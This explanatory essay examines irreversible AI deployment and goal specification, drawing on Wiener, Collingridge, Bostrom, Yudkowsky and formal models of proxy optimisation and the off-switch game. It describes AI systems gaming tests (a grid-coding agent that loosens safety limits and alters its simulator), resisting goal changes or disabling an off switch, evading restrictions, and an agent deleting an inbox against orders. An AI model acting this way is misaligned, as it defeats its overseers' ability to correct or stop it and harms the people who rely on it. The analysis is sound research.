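# Irreversible AI deployment and the problem of specifying goals for powerful systems

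## Wiener's warning and the terms of the question

Irreversible deployment means putting an AI system to use in a way that nobody can later undo, or that nobody will undo because doing so would cost too much or take too long. Goal specification means telling such a system what to achieve. The two problems are connected because a mistake in the goal matters most when nobody can fix it. Researchers disagree about what developers should do in that situation, and an article from 1960 already contains most of the points behind their disagreement.

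Its author was Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the assumption that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in, and that its makers can therefore interfere and change course whenever they like. His main counterexample was a program at IBM that learned to play checkers from the record of its earlier games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it was clearly better than the man who had programmed it. Wiener granted that people can in principle eventually understand any machine they build. But he worried that if a machine works faster than people can follow, they may understand what it did only after it has finished, when their criticism is useless.

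He then gave a deliberately mundane example. Suppose the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity. The owner could go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory would have worked as programmed, but the owner presumably wanted profit, and higher output raises profit only while people are buying the bottles.

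Wiener compared the factory to old stories about magic. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" a boy sets a broom to carrying water, cannot stop it, and nearly drowns before his master comes home. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" a father wishes on a talisman for £200. His son is soon killed by machinery at the factory where he works, and the company offers £200 in consolation. Wiener read these as stories about literal-minded helpers. A few years later, in *God and Golem, Inc*, he wrote that magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". He expected the same of machines that learn. If a general trains one on a war game whose rules for victory leave out his own side's survival, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but destroys the country.

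Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, rejected all of this in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in a passage that appears in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that a machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by rules the programmer supplied. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks machines have a will of their own, and some of Wiener's language about machines coming to dominate their makers invites it. But it doesn't address the bottle factory, which has no will and follows its instructions exactly. Trouble would also start with the "subsidiary intentions", because the programmer has not read through them in advance.

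Samuel held his position for two decades. In draft comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) called the fears "largely unjustified" and complained that people blamed the computer for human failings. That seems fair as a description of computing up to 1981. But Wiener had already argued in *God and Golem* that a partial and inadequate statement of human purposes had done little harm in the past only because the available techniques were too weak to carry it very far.

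### A correct purpose or the power to intervene

Wiener's central warning comes directly after the stories and concerns machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that we lack the data to intervene before it is complete. If we use such a machine, he writes, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really desire, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

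People often remember this as advice to get the purpose right. It is a conditional. Write G for "the purpose is right" and I for "we can intervene in time". Wiener's advice is: if not I, make sure of G. In logic, "if not I, then G" is equivalent to "I or G", so there are two ways to be safe, a correct purpose or the power to intervene. A developer who is confident of one can afford more doubt about the other. (Wiener does ask for slightly more than G. He wants us to be *sure* of it, and a developer who hit on the right goal by luck would not pass.)

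"Fast" and "irrevocable" are also separate conditions. People can repair a fast action afterwards if it is revocable, as when a bank reverses a mistaken payment, and they can interrupt an irrevocable action partway if it is slow, as when a court halts the felling of a forest. They can do neither when an action is both fast and irrevocable. "Fast" here has to mean fast compared with the people watching, since a bottle factory is not quick by any ordinary standard, but it got six months ahead of its owner.

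The power to intervene requires both a means of stopping the machine and information in time to use it. Wiener illustrated the difference by comparing paralysis, in which a patient cannot move his muscles, with locomotor ataxia, in which the muscles and motor nerves may be sound but the patient falls because he can no longer sense his body's position. The bottle manufacturer is like the ataxic patient, since he could have stopped the line on any morning of those six months had he known that he should.

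In an accident in February 2026, by contrast, the user knew of the problem almost at once but had no ready means of stopping it. Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, had connected her email to OpenClaw, an AI agent that handles correspondence and calendars, and had told it to confirm with her before acting. According to Krebs on Security (2026), it began rapidly deleting her inbox, and she later posted screenshots of the messages in which she ordered it to stop. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page adds that, by her account, the agent had lost the instruction to ask first when it compacted its context, meaning that it shortened its record of the conversation to save space. That page describes an attempt to delete emails, whereas Krebs describes mass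 deletion, so the size of the loss is unclear. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she had tried the agent beforehand on a small "toy" set of emails, where the safeguard that later failed on the full inbox had worked.

In *God and Golem* Wiener connected this to how people normally get what they want. They compare each intermediate result with what they expected and turn back if it looks wrong. They can't do this with a machine that nobody can inspect until it has reached its final goal. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first trial of a self-steering car unless it had a handle he could use to take over. He also doubted how far engineers could build in such safeguards in advance. A fail-safe device, such as a pump designed to empty itself rather than explode when it breaks, is useful against a danger the designer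 already understands but has very little value against one nobody has recognised.

### The same problem for a whole technology

Wiener closed the article with the more general claim that trouble arises whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, regardless of which is slower. His example was the individual scientist, whose working life covers only a small part of the process he contributes to. He thought it naive to assume that the faster we use new powers, the better.

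Twenty years later David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a similar mismatch between technologies and the societies that adopt them. He wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is young and easy to control, not enough is known about its harmful effects to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1997, *An Incrementalist View of Proposed Uses of Information Technology in Higher Education*). In Wiener's medical terms, a society has ataxia early on and paralysis later. This problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

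The obvious ways out of the dilemma are to predict better or to keep technologies easy to change for longer. Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless and chose the second. Croy explains that he preferred decisions whose flaws people can detect quickly and correct easily, and wanted people to keep checking a decision's actual consequences for signs of error. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling note that he called the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision its "control cost". He also listed warning signs of an inflexible technology, including long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

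Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, point out that Collingridge left "early" and "late" rather vague. The strength of the dilemma depends a good deal on whether there is a comfortable period between the two. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, goes further and argues from forty years of experience that the dilemma is real but much less disabling than its starkest form suggests. Air pollution was manageable because regulators understood the pollutants even when the machines emitting them were new. Civil aviation and nuclear power were manageable because a fairly small number of competent organisations ran them and engineers could build in layers of redundancy.

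That is a serious correction, but the article states a limit to it. Pollution control usually lagged behind the harm and then caught up, which counts as success only if natural systems do not collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. The article's harder cases include risks with newly identified causes, risks that depend heavily on how people respond to an innovation, and capabilities that are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined. General-purpose AI seems much closer to these cases than to sulphur dioxide pollution.

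### Irreversibility as a matter of degree

Wiener used "irrevocable" as if an action either can or cannot be undone. Collingridge's "costly and slow" is more useful because cost and delay vary by degree. For any deployment, it helps to ask who can undo it, how much that would cost, how long it would take, and what effects would remain.

The bottle factory is fairly easy to reverse, since the owner can halt it alone and within the day, leaving a debt and a lot of surplus bottles. The Monkey's Paw does badly on the last question, even though it offers a way to undo a wish. The parents use their second wish to bring their son back, but something arrives that they know is not their son in the flesh, and they use the third wish to send it away. Many real reversals are similar, in that someone can remove the cause but the effects remain.

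For AI systems, the question of *who* often settles the other questions. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can end access to it, but that does not undo what the model has already done. If the developer has published the model for anyone to copy, no single party can recall every copy. In a 1949 essay that he left unpublished and that Vice quotes, Wiener wrote, "The genie in the bottle will not willingly go back in the bottle." Other deployments stay in place even though somebody could reverse them, because too many other things have come to depend on them.

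### Terms

Writers on these subjects use several of the following words loosely. Here they have fixed meanings.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Putting an AI system to use where its outputs affect the world, inside the developer's own company or in public | A kitchen serves a new dish, to its own staff or to paying guests |
| Irreversible | Impossible to restore to the earlier state, or so costly or slow to restore that nobody will; a matter of degree | Someone fells a two-hundred-year-old oak |
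| Objective | What a system is told or trained to achieve, as actually written down or scored | The address a driver typed into the satnav, including the typing error |
| Proxy | A measurable stand-in for what the designer wants, used as the objective | Exam marks in place of learning |
| Optimiser | A process that searches for whatever scores highest on an objective | A travel site's search for the cheapest flight, whatever the layover |
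| Reward hacking | Scoring well on the stated objective by a route its designer did not intend | A child who earns money for each plate washed dirties the clean ones |
| Correctable system ("corrigible" in the literature) | One that lets its operators change its objective or switch it off | A taxi driver accepts a new destination halfway |
| Hosted model | An AI model that runs only on computers its developer controls, so that the developer can change or end access | A film on a streaming service |
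| Open weights | A model whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that training sets, so that anyone can copy and alter it | A recipe in a newspaper |
| Rollback | Replacing a deployed model with an earlier version | A bus company goes back to last year's timetable |
| Option value | What it is worth to keep a choice open until more is known | The extra price of a refundable ticket |
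| Lock-in | A state in which leaving a technology costs more than staying with it, even if a better one exists | A country keeps its plug shape because every appliance fits it |

### Five views

People who take Wiener's conditional seriously draw different conclusions from it. Some argue that developers must get the goal right before they start a powerful system because they may have no second chance, and cite formal results on what happens when a goal leaves something out. Others think nobody will write down a complete goal, so developers should build systems that accept correction while they run. A third group wants to release AI in steps because they think use reveals faults that forethought cannot. Advocates of waiting answer that when a step cannot be undone, it is worth waiting until more is known. Their opponents reply that delay also does irreversible harm, such as the deaths of people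 whom an earlier cure would have saved.

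## The view that the goal must be right before the system starts

Some researchers who accept Wiener's conditional think nobody should count on being able to intervene against a system much more capable than its operators, so everything depends on the purpose it starts with. They also think that almost any purpose a person would write down is badly wrong, and that more careful wording won't fix it. (They usually add that there will be only one try, which is a separate claim.)

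### What a wish leaves out

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagined a device called the Outcome Pump. It contains a small time machine that repeatedly resets time until a specified outcome happens. It has no mind and doesn't take instructions in English. Its owner uses a wheelchair, and his elderly mother is inside a burning building. He shows the Pump a photograph of her and sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes, and the blast throws her body well away from the building.

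If he added a rule against scattering the building, she could still fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. He could require that she survive, but he would also like her to be unburned, not traumatised, and still in touch with the people she knows. He would accept the death of the family dog if that saved her, though he would rather avoid it, but he would not accept the death of a bystander. Each new rule records one more of his judgments, but the Pump can always meet the goal in a way that no rule covers. Yudkowsky concluded that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He granted that a finite description of that morality exists, but he thought it would be very long.

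The Pump also has an emergency stop, the Regret Button. Every formula automatically gives a huge penalty to futures in which the user presses it. In the story, a burning beam kills the user as he reaches for the button. A future in which he can't press it avoids the penalty just as well as one in which he has no reason to, so the emergency stop has the same problem it was supposed to solve.

The result depends heavily on how strongly the Pump changes the probabilities. Suppose that without the Pump, there is a one-in-ten chance that a firefighter carries the mother out and a one-in-a-million chance that an explosion throws her further. If the formula favours the explosion by ten to one, the firefighter's rescue is still 10,000 times as likely. The explosion becomes likelier only if the formula favours it by more than 100,000 to one. A weak optimiser with a bad goal will therefore mostly do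 something ordinary, and its owner may conclude that the goal was fine.

Some readers later thought the essay predicted that machines would fail to understand human values. That prediction would look poor now that language models interpret ordinary requests fairly well. Yudkowsky rejected this reading in a May 2024 note. He wrote that the essay was about the complexity of what someone would have to get a machine to want, and that he had never doubted that a superintelligence could predict or understand human preferences.

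### Paperclips and perverse instantiation

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) considered a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It bears no grudge against people, but they and their cities are made of material it could use for something else.

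Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, also explained why people might be unable to correct the goal afterwards. A system that ranks its options by how well they serve its present goal will rank "acquire a different goal" low. If its goal is to make paperclips, for example, it will make fewer of them once it stops caring about them. Bostrom used this argument mainly to reassure readers that a superintelligence that starts out friendly won't deliberately stop being friendly. The same argument implies that a superintelligence with a bad goal will keep it and resist attempts to change it. He restricted the reasoning to systems with a definite top goal, which he thought people may not have. It isn't obvious that a trained language model has one either.

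His later book *Superintelligence* calls the general problem "perverse instantiation". Katja Grace's reading-group guide to the book, *Superintelligence 12* (2014), explains that this happens when an AI does what someone asked, but the most effective way of doing so turns out to be unforeseen and destructive. An AI with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their facial muscles. John Danaher, in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, suggests that people overlook such methods because their natural biases and filters lead them to imagine an AI that tells jokes. A superintelligence may lack those filters.

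The term is a bit too broad if it counts every unforeseen solution as perverse. A chess program's best moves are often ones its programmers would never have found, and they don't object to them. A solution is a problem when the designers would reject it once they saw it.

An AI can also satisfy a faulty goal in the intended way for a long time. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, the goal is to make a project's sponsor happy. At first the AI can do this only by being pleasant, answering questions and earning money. The sponsor gets happier as the AI improves. Eventually the AI can put electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which satisfies the goal more reliably.

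Giving the AI a modest goal may not help much. As Grace recounts Bostrom's argument, an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips could finish the job and then keep acquiring resources to become more certain that there are ten. A commenter on the guide suggested telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then stop, without killing anyone or preventing the world from going on as usual. If an AI can't understand the second part, the commenter asked, why assume it can understand "make ten paperclips"? This is a fair objection to arguments that depend on the AI misunderstanding its instructions. In Grace's summary, Bostrom answers this kind of objection by saying that the AI does know what people meant, but its goal is what they wrote. Whether trained systems behave this way is an empirical question that the thought experiments can't settle.

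*Edge instantiation*, an article on the tendency of strong optimisers to choose extreme solutions, traces the smiling example to Bill Hibbard, who suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, which developers could train with pictures of smiling people. The article claims that the problem is real and that most simple patches don't fix it, though it doesn't treat the problem as unsolvable.

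### Why the optimiser spends what the goal omits

A paperclip maker would not destroy forests just because it was indifferent to them. The argument also depends on the premise that forests use up resources the paperclip maker could use to make paperclips.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) builds a mathematical model around that premise. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that a human cares about. The human's utility rises whenever any attribute rises. Raising an attribute uses up more of a limited resource, and each attribute has a minimum value. The human gives a robot a proxy for this utility that depends on only some of the attributes. The robot, which has no access to the human's utility, then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

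They prove (Theorem 1) that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. Suppose some omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The robot could reduce it slightly and spend the freed resource on an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the world could not yet have settled.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is A + B + C + D, and the limit on attention and space is A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality is harder, and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers use A + B as the proxy. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the site starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with diverse content and a healthy community but very little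 revenue. Suppose also that the robot always uses the full budget and keeps A equal to B and C equal to D.

| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy, A + B | Utility, A + B + C + D |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4) | 6 | 18.8 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At the start, giving up a little of C gains about seven times as much A, because squaring means that each added unit of anything uses more resources than the one before. This trade raises the designers' utility as well as the proxy. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the exchange is one for one, and no feasible state has higher utility. By (7, 7, 1, 1) giving up a little of C gains only a seventh as much A, but the robot keeps trading because the proxy counts A and ignores C. From there to the end, the proxy rises by 0.14 while utility falls by almost 1.9.

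A manager who watched only the proxy would see improvement throughout, and until it reached 10 the improvement would be real.

The final loss is modest, though, because C and D can't fall below zero. A site that started at (10, 0, 0, 0), with a utility of 10, would end up better off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the result of Theorem 1 may not be bad. The omitted attributes end at their minimum, and the human's loss depends on how bad that minimum is.

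### When the loss has no limit

Their Theorem 2 addresses that question. For any level of utility u, however low, pushing the proxy to its limit will, under one condition, bring utility down to u or below if the floor on even one omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every proxy that omits at least one attribute, is continuous, and rises with each attribute it includes.

The condition is that, for every u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact. Loosely, this means that nobody can move the world endlessly in any direction without running out of resources or lowering utility below u. The condition is also necessary, because without it the guarantee of a loss does not hold for some incomplete proxy and some path.

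The theorem follows from considering all the feasible states with utility of at least u. These states form a compact set, so one of them has the highest proxy score. If the floor is low enough, an omitted attribute can be reduced slightly from that state and the freed resources used to increase something in the proxy. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score than any state with utility of at least u, so its utility must be below u. A robot that maximizes the proxy will therefore also end up with utility below u.

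The website can't illustrate this, even without its floors. The model requires lower levels of an attribute to use fewer resources, but a negative number has a positive square, so reducing C from 0 to −7 would use up resources instead of freeing them. The example works if an attribute at level s instead uses e^s of a total budget of 4, because cutting an attribute then always frees resources, though less and less. The best state is then (0, 0, 0, 0), with a utility of zero. If the floor for C and D is −5, a robot that maximises A + B ends with a proxy score of about 1.38 and a utility of about −8.6. If the floor is −50, it ends with a proxy score of about 1.39 and a utility of about −98.6. The lower floor reduces the human's utility by about 90 and raises the proxy score by less than 0.01.

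Incomplete goals don't always have this effect. If the budget were simply A + B + C + D ≤ 20, each unit taken from C would allow exactly one more unit of A. A robot that wasted nothing could keep reducing C and D forever without changing the total. The theorem's condition rules out this case. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain that the condition tends to hold when each additional unit of an attribute adds less benefit, or uses more resources, than the last. That describes most things people value, such as sleep and living space.

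Outcomes can be "arbitrarily bad" only in a mathematical sense, because real attributes have lower limits. A person's health, for example, can't get worse than death. Even so, if a system has enough power over the world, something its goal omits could clearly get bad enough to outweigh everything gained.

### Changing the goal along the way

The same model also provides an argument that the goal need not be right at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the human look at the world at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. These checks achieve little by themselves, because the robot might destroy an enormous amount of some omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the first check. The human can guarantee against a loss only by switching the robot off immediately, which also rules out any gain.

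They therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces omitted attributes only to put the freed resource into the proxy. They define an attribute's "sensitivity" as the utility the robot would add by spending a little more of the resource on it. If the proxy consists of the attributes with the highest sensitivities, any sufficiently small move that raises the proxy also raises utility. When the ranking of sensitivities changes, the human writes a new proxy.

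In the website example, the sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s). At (1, 1, 7, 7), this gives 1/2 for A and B and 1/14 for C and D, so A + B is the right proxy at first. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are equal and the robot should stop. If the designers check slightly late, at about (5.5, 5.5, 4.4, 4.4), they have lost only about 0.1 of the maximum of 20. If their next check comes at (7, 7, 1, 1), they have lost the whole gain.

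An incomplete goal can therefore be good enough if someone replaces it in time. The guarantee also makes Wiener's "fast" more precise. Between two checks, the robot can move the world by at most its speed multiplied by the interval, and that movement must not take the world outside the region where the current proxy is reliable.

Another remedy in the model is a robot that leaves every attribute omitted from the proxy unchanged. Any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain, and if the proxy is also updated regularly, the robot reaches the best feasible state. This would be difficult because the robot would have to avoid disturbing a long list of things that nobody has written down.

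The interactive result also makes large assumptions about the human's control and knowledge. The off switch works instantly and the robot never interferes with it, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say developers would have to ensure. The human also sees the whole state of the world and knows the sensitivity of every attribute. That seems generous, given that the designers left community well-being out of the proxy because it was so hard to measure. Nothing in the model is irreversible. If C has fallen to 1, the designers can make C + D the new proxy and the robot will raise C again, whereas a real website may never win back a community that has left.

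People who think the goal must be right from the start can accept all of this mathematics. They deny that the off switch would keep working against a system capable enough to matter. The model provides no evidence for either side of that dispute, because it assumes that the switch works.

### How much a safe goal would have to contain

Yudkowsky claimed that a safe wish must be as large as a whole morality, but he gave no figure for that size. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates a lower bound. In the paper, an objective is consequentialist if it scores only outcomes and ignores the actions that produced them, as "cure cancer" does. Training a system to imitate people is different because it scores the actions themselves. In the paper's model, the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns how its environment works. The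 agent then learns the environment completely and chooses the behaviour with the highest expected score.

They define catastrophe by comparing two baselines:

- The contemporary value is the best expected result of behaviour chosen with no information about the environment or about what the designer wants. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there. This is useless but harmless, and it represents the state of things before anyone deploys a capable system.
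- The primordial value is the best expected result when a fully capable agent maximises an objective that contains no information about what the designer wants. A superintelligent robot might, for example, maximise the score that a random network gives to its camera images. It would rearrange the world into whatever scored highest, which might look like nothing we know.

Marklund and colleagues consider situations where, on a scale from −1 to 1, the contemporary value is well above zero and the primordial value is close to zero. They place a safety threshold between the two and count any result below the threshold as a catastrophe. An incompetent agent is safe by this definition, and the danger comes from a competent agent with the wrong objective.

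Their main theorem gives the least information about the designer's preferences that an objective must contain if the expected result is to stay above the threshold:

information in bits ≥ (1/p) × D(T, ε)

Here p is the probability that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome to attain if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. T is the safety threshold. ε is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, and is usually tiny. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are, here for coins that land heads with probabilities T and ε. D grows roughly in proportion to the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome.

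The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. A designer might vet 100 outcomes, rank them at the top and leave the rest in arbitrary order. If each outcome has only a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, then almost certainly none of the 100 will be. The agent will then go down the list to the first outcome it can reach, which nobody has vetted. A safe objective needs about 1/p vetted outcomes for one of them to be attainable.

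For a software agent that maintains a company's code, Marklund and colleagues suggest that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and that a sufficient plan might list millions or billions of them. No designer could supply that much. But the estimate is an illustration, and the formula can give much smaller numbers. If T is 0.5 and ε is one in a million, D is about 9 bits. Even if p is one in a billion, the bound is then roughly nine billion bits, or a little over a gigabyte. That would be a lot of human judgment to collect, but far less than a billion terabytes. The bound is only a minimum, so the true requirement could be higher. It depends on how rare safe outcomes are and how unpredictable the environment is, and nobody has measured either for a real system.

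The theorem also assumes that the agent can't infer anything about the value of one outcome from the value of another. But someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most blackouts. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same value, and the values of different groups are unrelated. They argue that just as much information may be required, but their argument assumes that all the outcomes in a group are attainable or unattainable together. "The lights stay on" covers a huge number of possible futures, and it seems much easier to bring about at least one of them than any particular one. If so, p is larger and the bound falls. They leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to later work, and this seems to me the weakest step between the theorem and its alarming conclusion.

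Their example of a catastrophe is more concrete. An electricity company has a superintelligent coding agent run the software for its grid, and scores it on the number of outages and on whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when sensor readings cross a safety limit. The agent reduces outages by loosening the limits, and modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. Both scores improve while the risk of a major blackout rises. The company could easily have prohibited either trick if it had thought of it beforehand, but as with the Outcome Pump, the difficulty is that there are many other tricks it would also have to anticipate.

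Marklund and colleagues also prove that a limited agent can do well with a poor objective, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer communicates, some combination of objective and restraint lets the agent beat the contemporary value. The restraint in their model is a penalty for departing from uninformed behaviour. Developers do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original version during further training, or stop the training early. The result requires that some of the best uninformed behaviours turn out better than others in the actual environment. The proof doesn't show how to find a suitable combination, and the gain might be very small.

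### Where the assumptions matter

Both models assume an optimiser that maximises its objective fully. Real systems have limited time and ability, and they may have other objectives too. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) presents an economic model in which an AI agent values both its firm's expected profit and a proxy score from an unauthorised task. The score grows with the logarithm of the capacity the agent diverts to that task, so each further gain requires more capacity than the last. The agent stops diverting capacity when a further gain in score is worth less to it than the income the firm would lose, so the misalignment harms the firm without ruining it. But this result depends on the agent valuing the firm's success, which Yudkowsky and Bostrom think is hard to arrange.

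*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that partial optimisation is safe only if someone knows when to stop. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If the gap between a proxy and the real goal takes extreme values more often than the goal itself does, the options with the very highest proxy scores will mostly be those where the proxy is least accurate. The paper concludes that nobody can locate the stopping point in advance, and recommends limiting optimisation on principle. The stopping point in the website example, (5, 5, 5, 5), is easy to find only because the example includes the true utility.

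Assuming a fixed objective is less realistic, since developers revise objectives all the time. Marklund and colleagues say that an agent should do better if it keeps learning what its designer wants, by asking questions and receiving feedback as it acts. They leave open when this would be enough to avert catastrophe. But a system that learns from continuous feedback still has something to maximise. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, point out that long-term training on human approval can amount to maximising approval, which is also a proxy.

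The assumption that goals score only outcomes has the strongest defence. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, argue that the most valuable tasks require such goals. Nobody can list the steps for curing cancer as they could for baking a cake, so the instruction has to describe success and leave the method to the system. The system will also meet obstacles that nobody foresaw, and it must judge new ways around them by whether they lead to the desired result.

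This shows that the instruction has to include an outcome, but not that the system must treat every route to it as equally acceptable. Barnett and Gillen themselves give examples of constraints on how a system acts, such as always behaving kindly or following a certain procedure. A list of forbidden actions would be as incomplete as any wish. Imitation is more promising, because a system that learns to act as people do may also pick up many of their unstated standards. It is less clear how many of those standards it would keep once it has to do things no person has ever done.

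Many current systems don't fit the models neatly. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often stop training early and then deploy a system with fixed parameters. Such a system isn't explicitly maximising anything while people use it, but it might behave as though it were. The researchers call for further work on when such systems are safe.

### The extreme version of the claim

Kovarik and colleagues define "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" as the hypothesis that virtually any goal, "pursued to the extreme, will result in the extinction of humanity". They call this the weak version because it makes no prediction about whether any real system will optimise that hard. They examine what a mathematical model would need to contain to test the usual argument for the hypothesis, but don't say whether they believe the hypothesis itself.

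That argument has four steps. First, people can't specify their values perfectly, because concepts such as "happy" or "alive" are hard to define in terms of physics. Second, an optimiser with a faulty goal has reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource. Third, enough disruption would kill everyone, because humans depend on their bodies and environment. Fourth, a sufficiently powerful system will get around restrictions. Kovarik and colleagues illustrate the last step with a robot whose owners draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot, damage its own cameras so it can't see the line, or rub out the chalk.

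A model that tests this argument must therefore not treat human concerns as basic ingredients of its world. It must let the agent take almost anything apart, and it must include an outcome that represents extinction. It also needs at least one way for the agent to get around restrictions, such as other agents to manipulate or an off switch that is itself a physical object. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model does not meet some of these requirements, because human concerns are the coordinates of its world and its off switch works by definition. It is still good evidence for the narrower claim that optimising an incomplete goal under scarcity eventually does harm.

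Kovarik and colleagues suspect that any model with all the required features would be too complicated to solve. Experiments are also difficult, since a direct one might require the kind of system that people are worried about. They conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the risk, if it exists. They also suggest splitting the question into smaller parts and studying those separately. The most useful part for a developer would probably be how strongly a system can optimise for a given goal before it starts to do harm, which the weak version leaves out.

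## The view that the goal should stay open to correction

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and lead author of a widely used AI textbook, agrees that any goal a person writes down for a powerful machine will be wrong. He wants developers to stop giving machines fixed goals and instead build machines that try to do what people want while remaining unsure what that is.

Wolchover (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem*, lists three principles from Russell's book *Human Compatible*. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

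Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) offers an analogy. Someone writes down what they want, locks the paper in a safe deposit box, and tells a machine to maximise whatever is written on it. The machine guesses "paperclips" and makes some. When its owner shouts that this is not what the paper says, the machine treats the shouting as evidence about the paper and a reason to stop, whereas a machine with the fixed goal of making paperclips would treat it only as an obstacle.

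Russell developed inverse reinforcement learning in 1998 as a method for learning preferences. It uses a person's behaviour to infer what score they seem to be pursuing, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a score and finds behaviour that earns a high one. One demonstration is rarely enough to infer the score. Wolchover describes a robot at the University of Texas that watched someone put a fork to the left of a plate, which could have meant either that forks go to the left of plates or that they go on that spot on the table. With new algorithms, the robot learned the pattern after a few demonstrations.

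### The off-switch game

The main formal argument for this design comes from a simple game-theoretic model. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that is trying to maximise its human owner's utility but doesn't know how much the action it is considering is worth to her. The robot can act at once without consulting her, or switch itself off, which is worth zero. It can also tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

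Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. She knows which value is correct, but she presses the wrong button with probability e.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | +10 | 0 | 6 |
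| Defer to a human who errs with probability e | 10(1 − e) | −10e | 6 − 10e |

Deferring to a human who never errs is worth 4 more than acting, because she blocks the action in the 40% of cases where its value to her would be −10. If she errs with probability e, deferring is worth 6 − 10e and acting is worth 2, so deferring is still better as long as e is below 0.4.

This robot defers because her decision contains information that it lacks, not because a rule requires it to obey. If she tossed a coin instead, e would be 0.5 and deferring would be worth only 1, so the robot would do better to act.

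The threshold depends on how confident the robot is. With these payoffs, a robot that gives the action a probability p of being good, where p is at least one half, should defer only if the human's error rate e is below 1 − p, the robot's own chance of being wrong. At p = 0.99, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring to a perfect human is worth 9.9, so the robot should not defer if the human's error rate is above 1%. A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by deferring, and does worse if the human might err.

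Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human is rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the robot believes about the action's value. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They also prove that for a robot that is certain of her preferences, deferring is optimal only if she is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a version where the human sends the robot a signal about her preferences. If her rationality is limited, a robot that is certain of her preferences will disable the switch.

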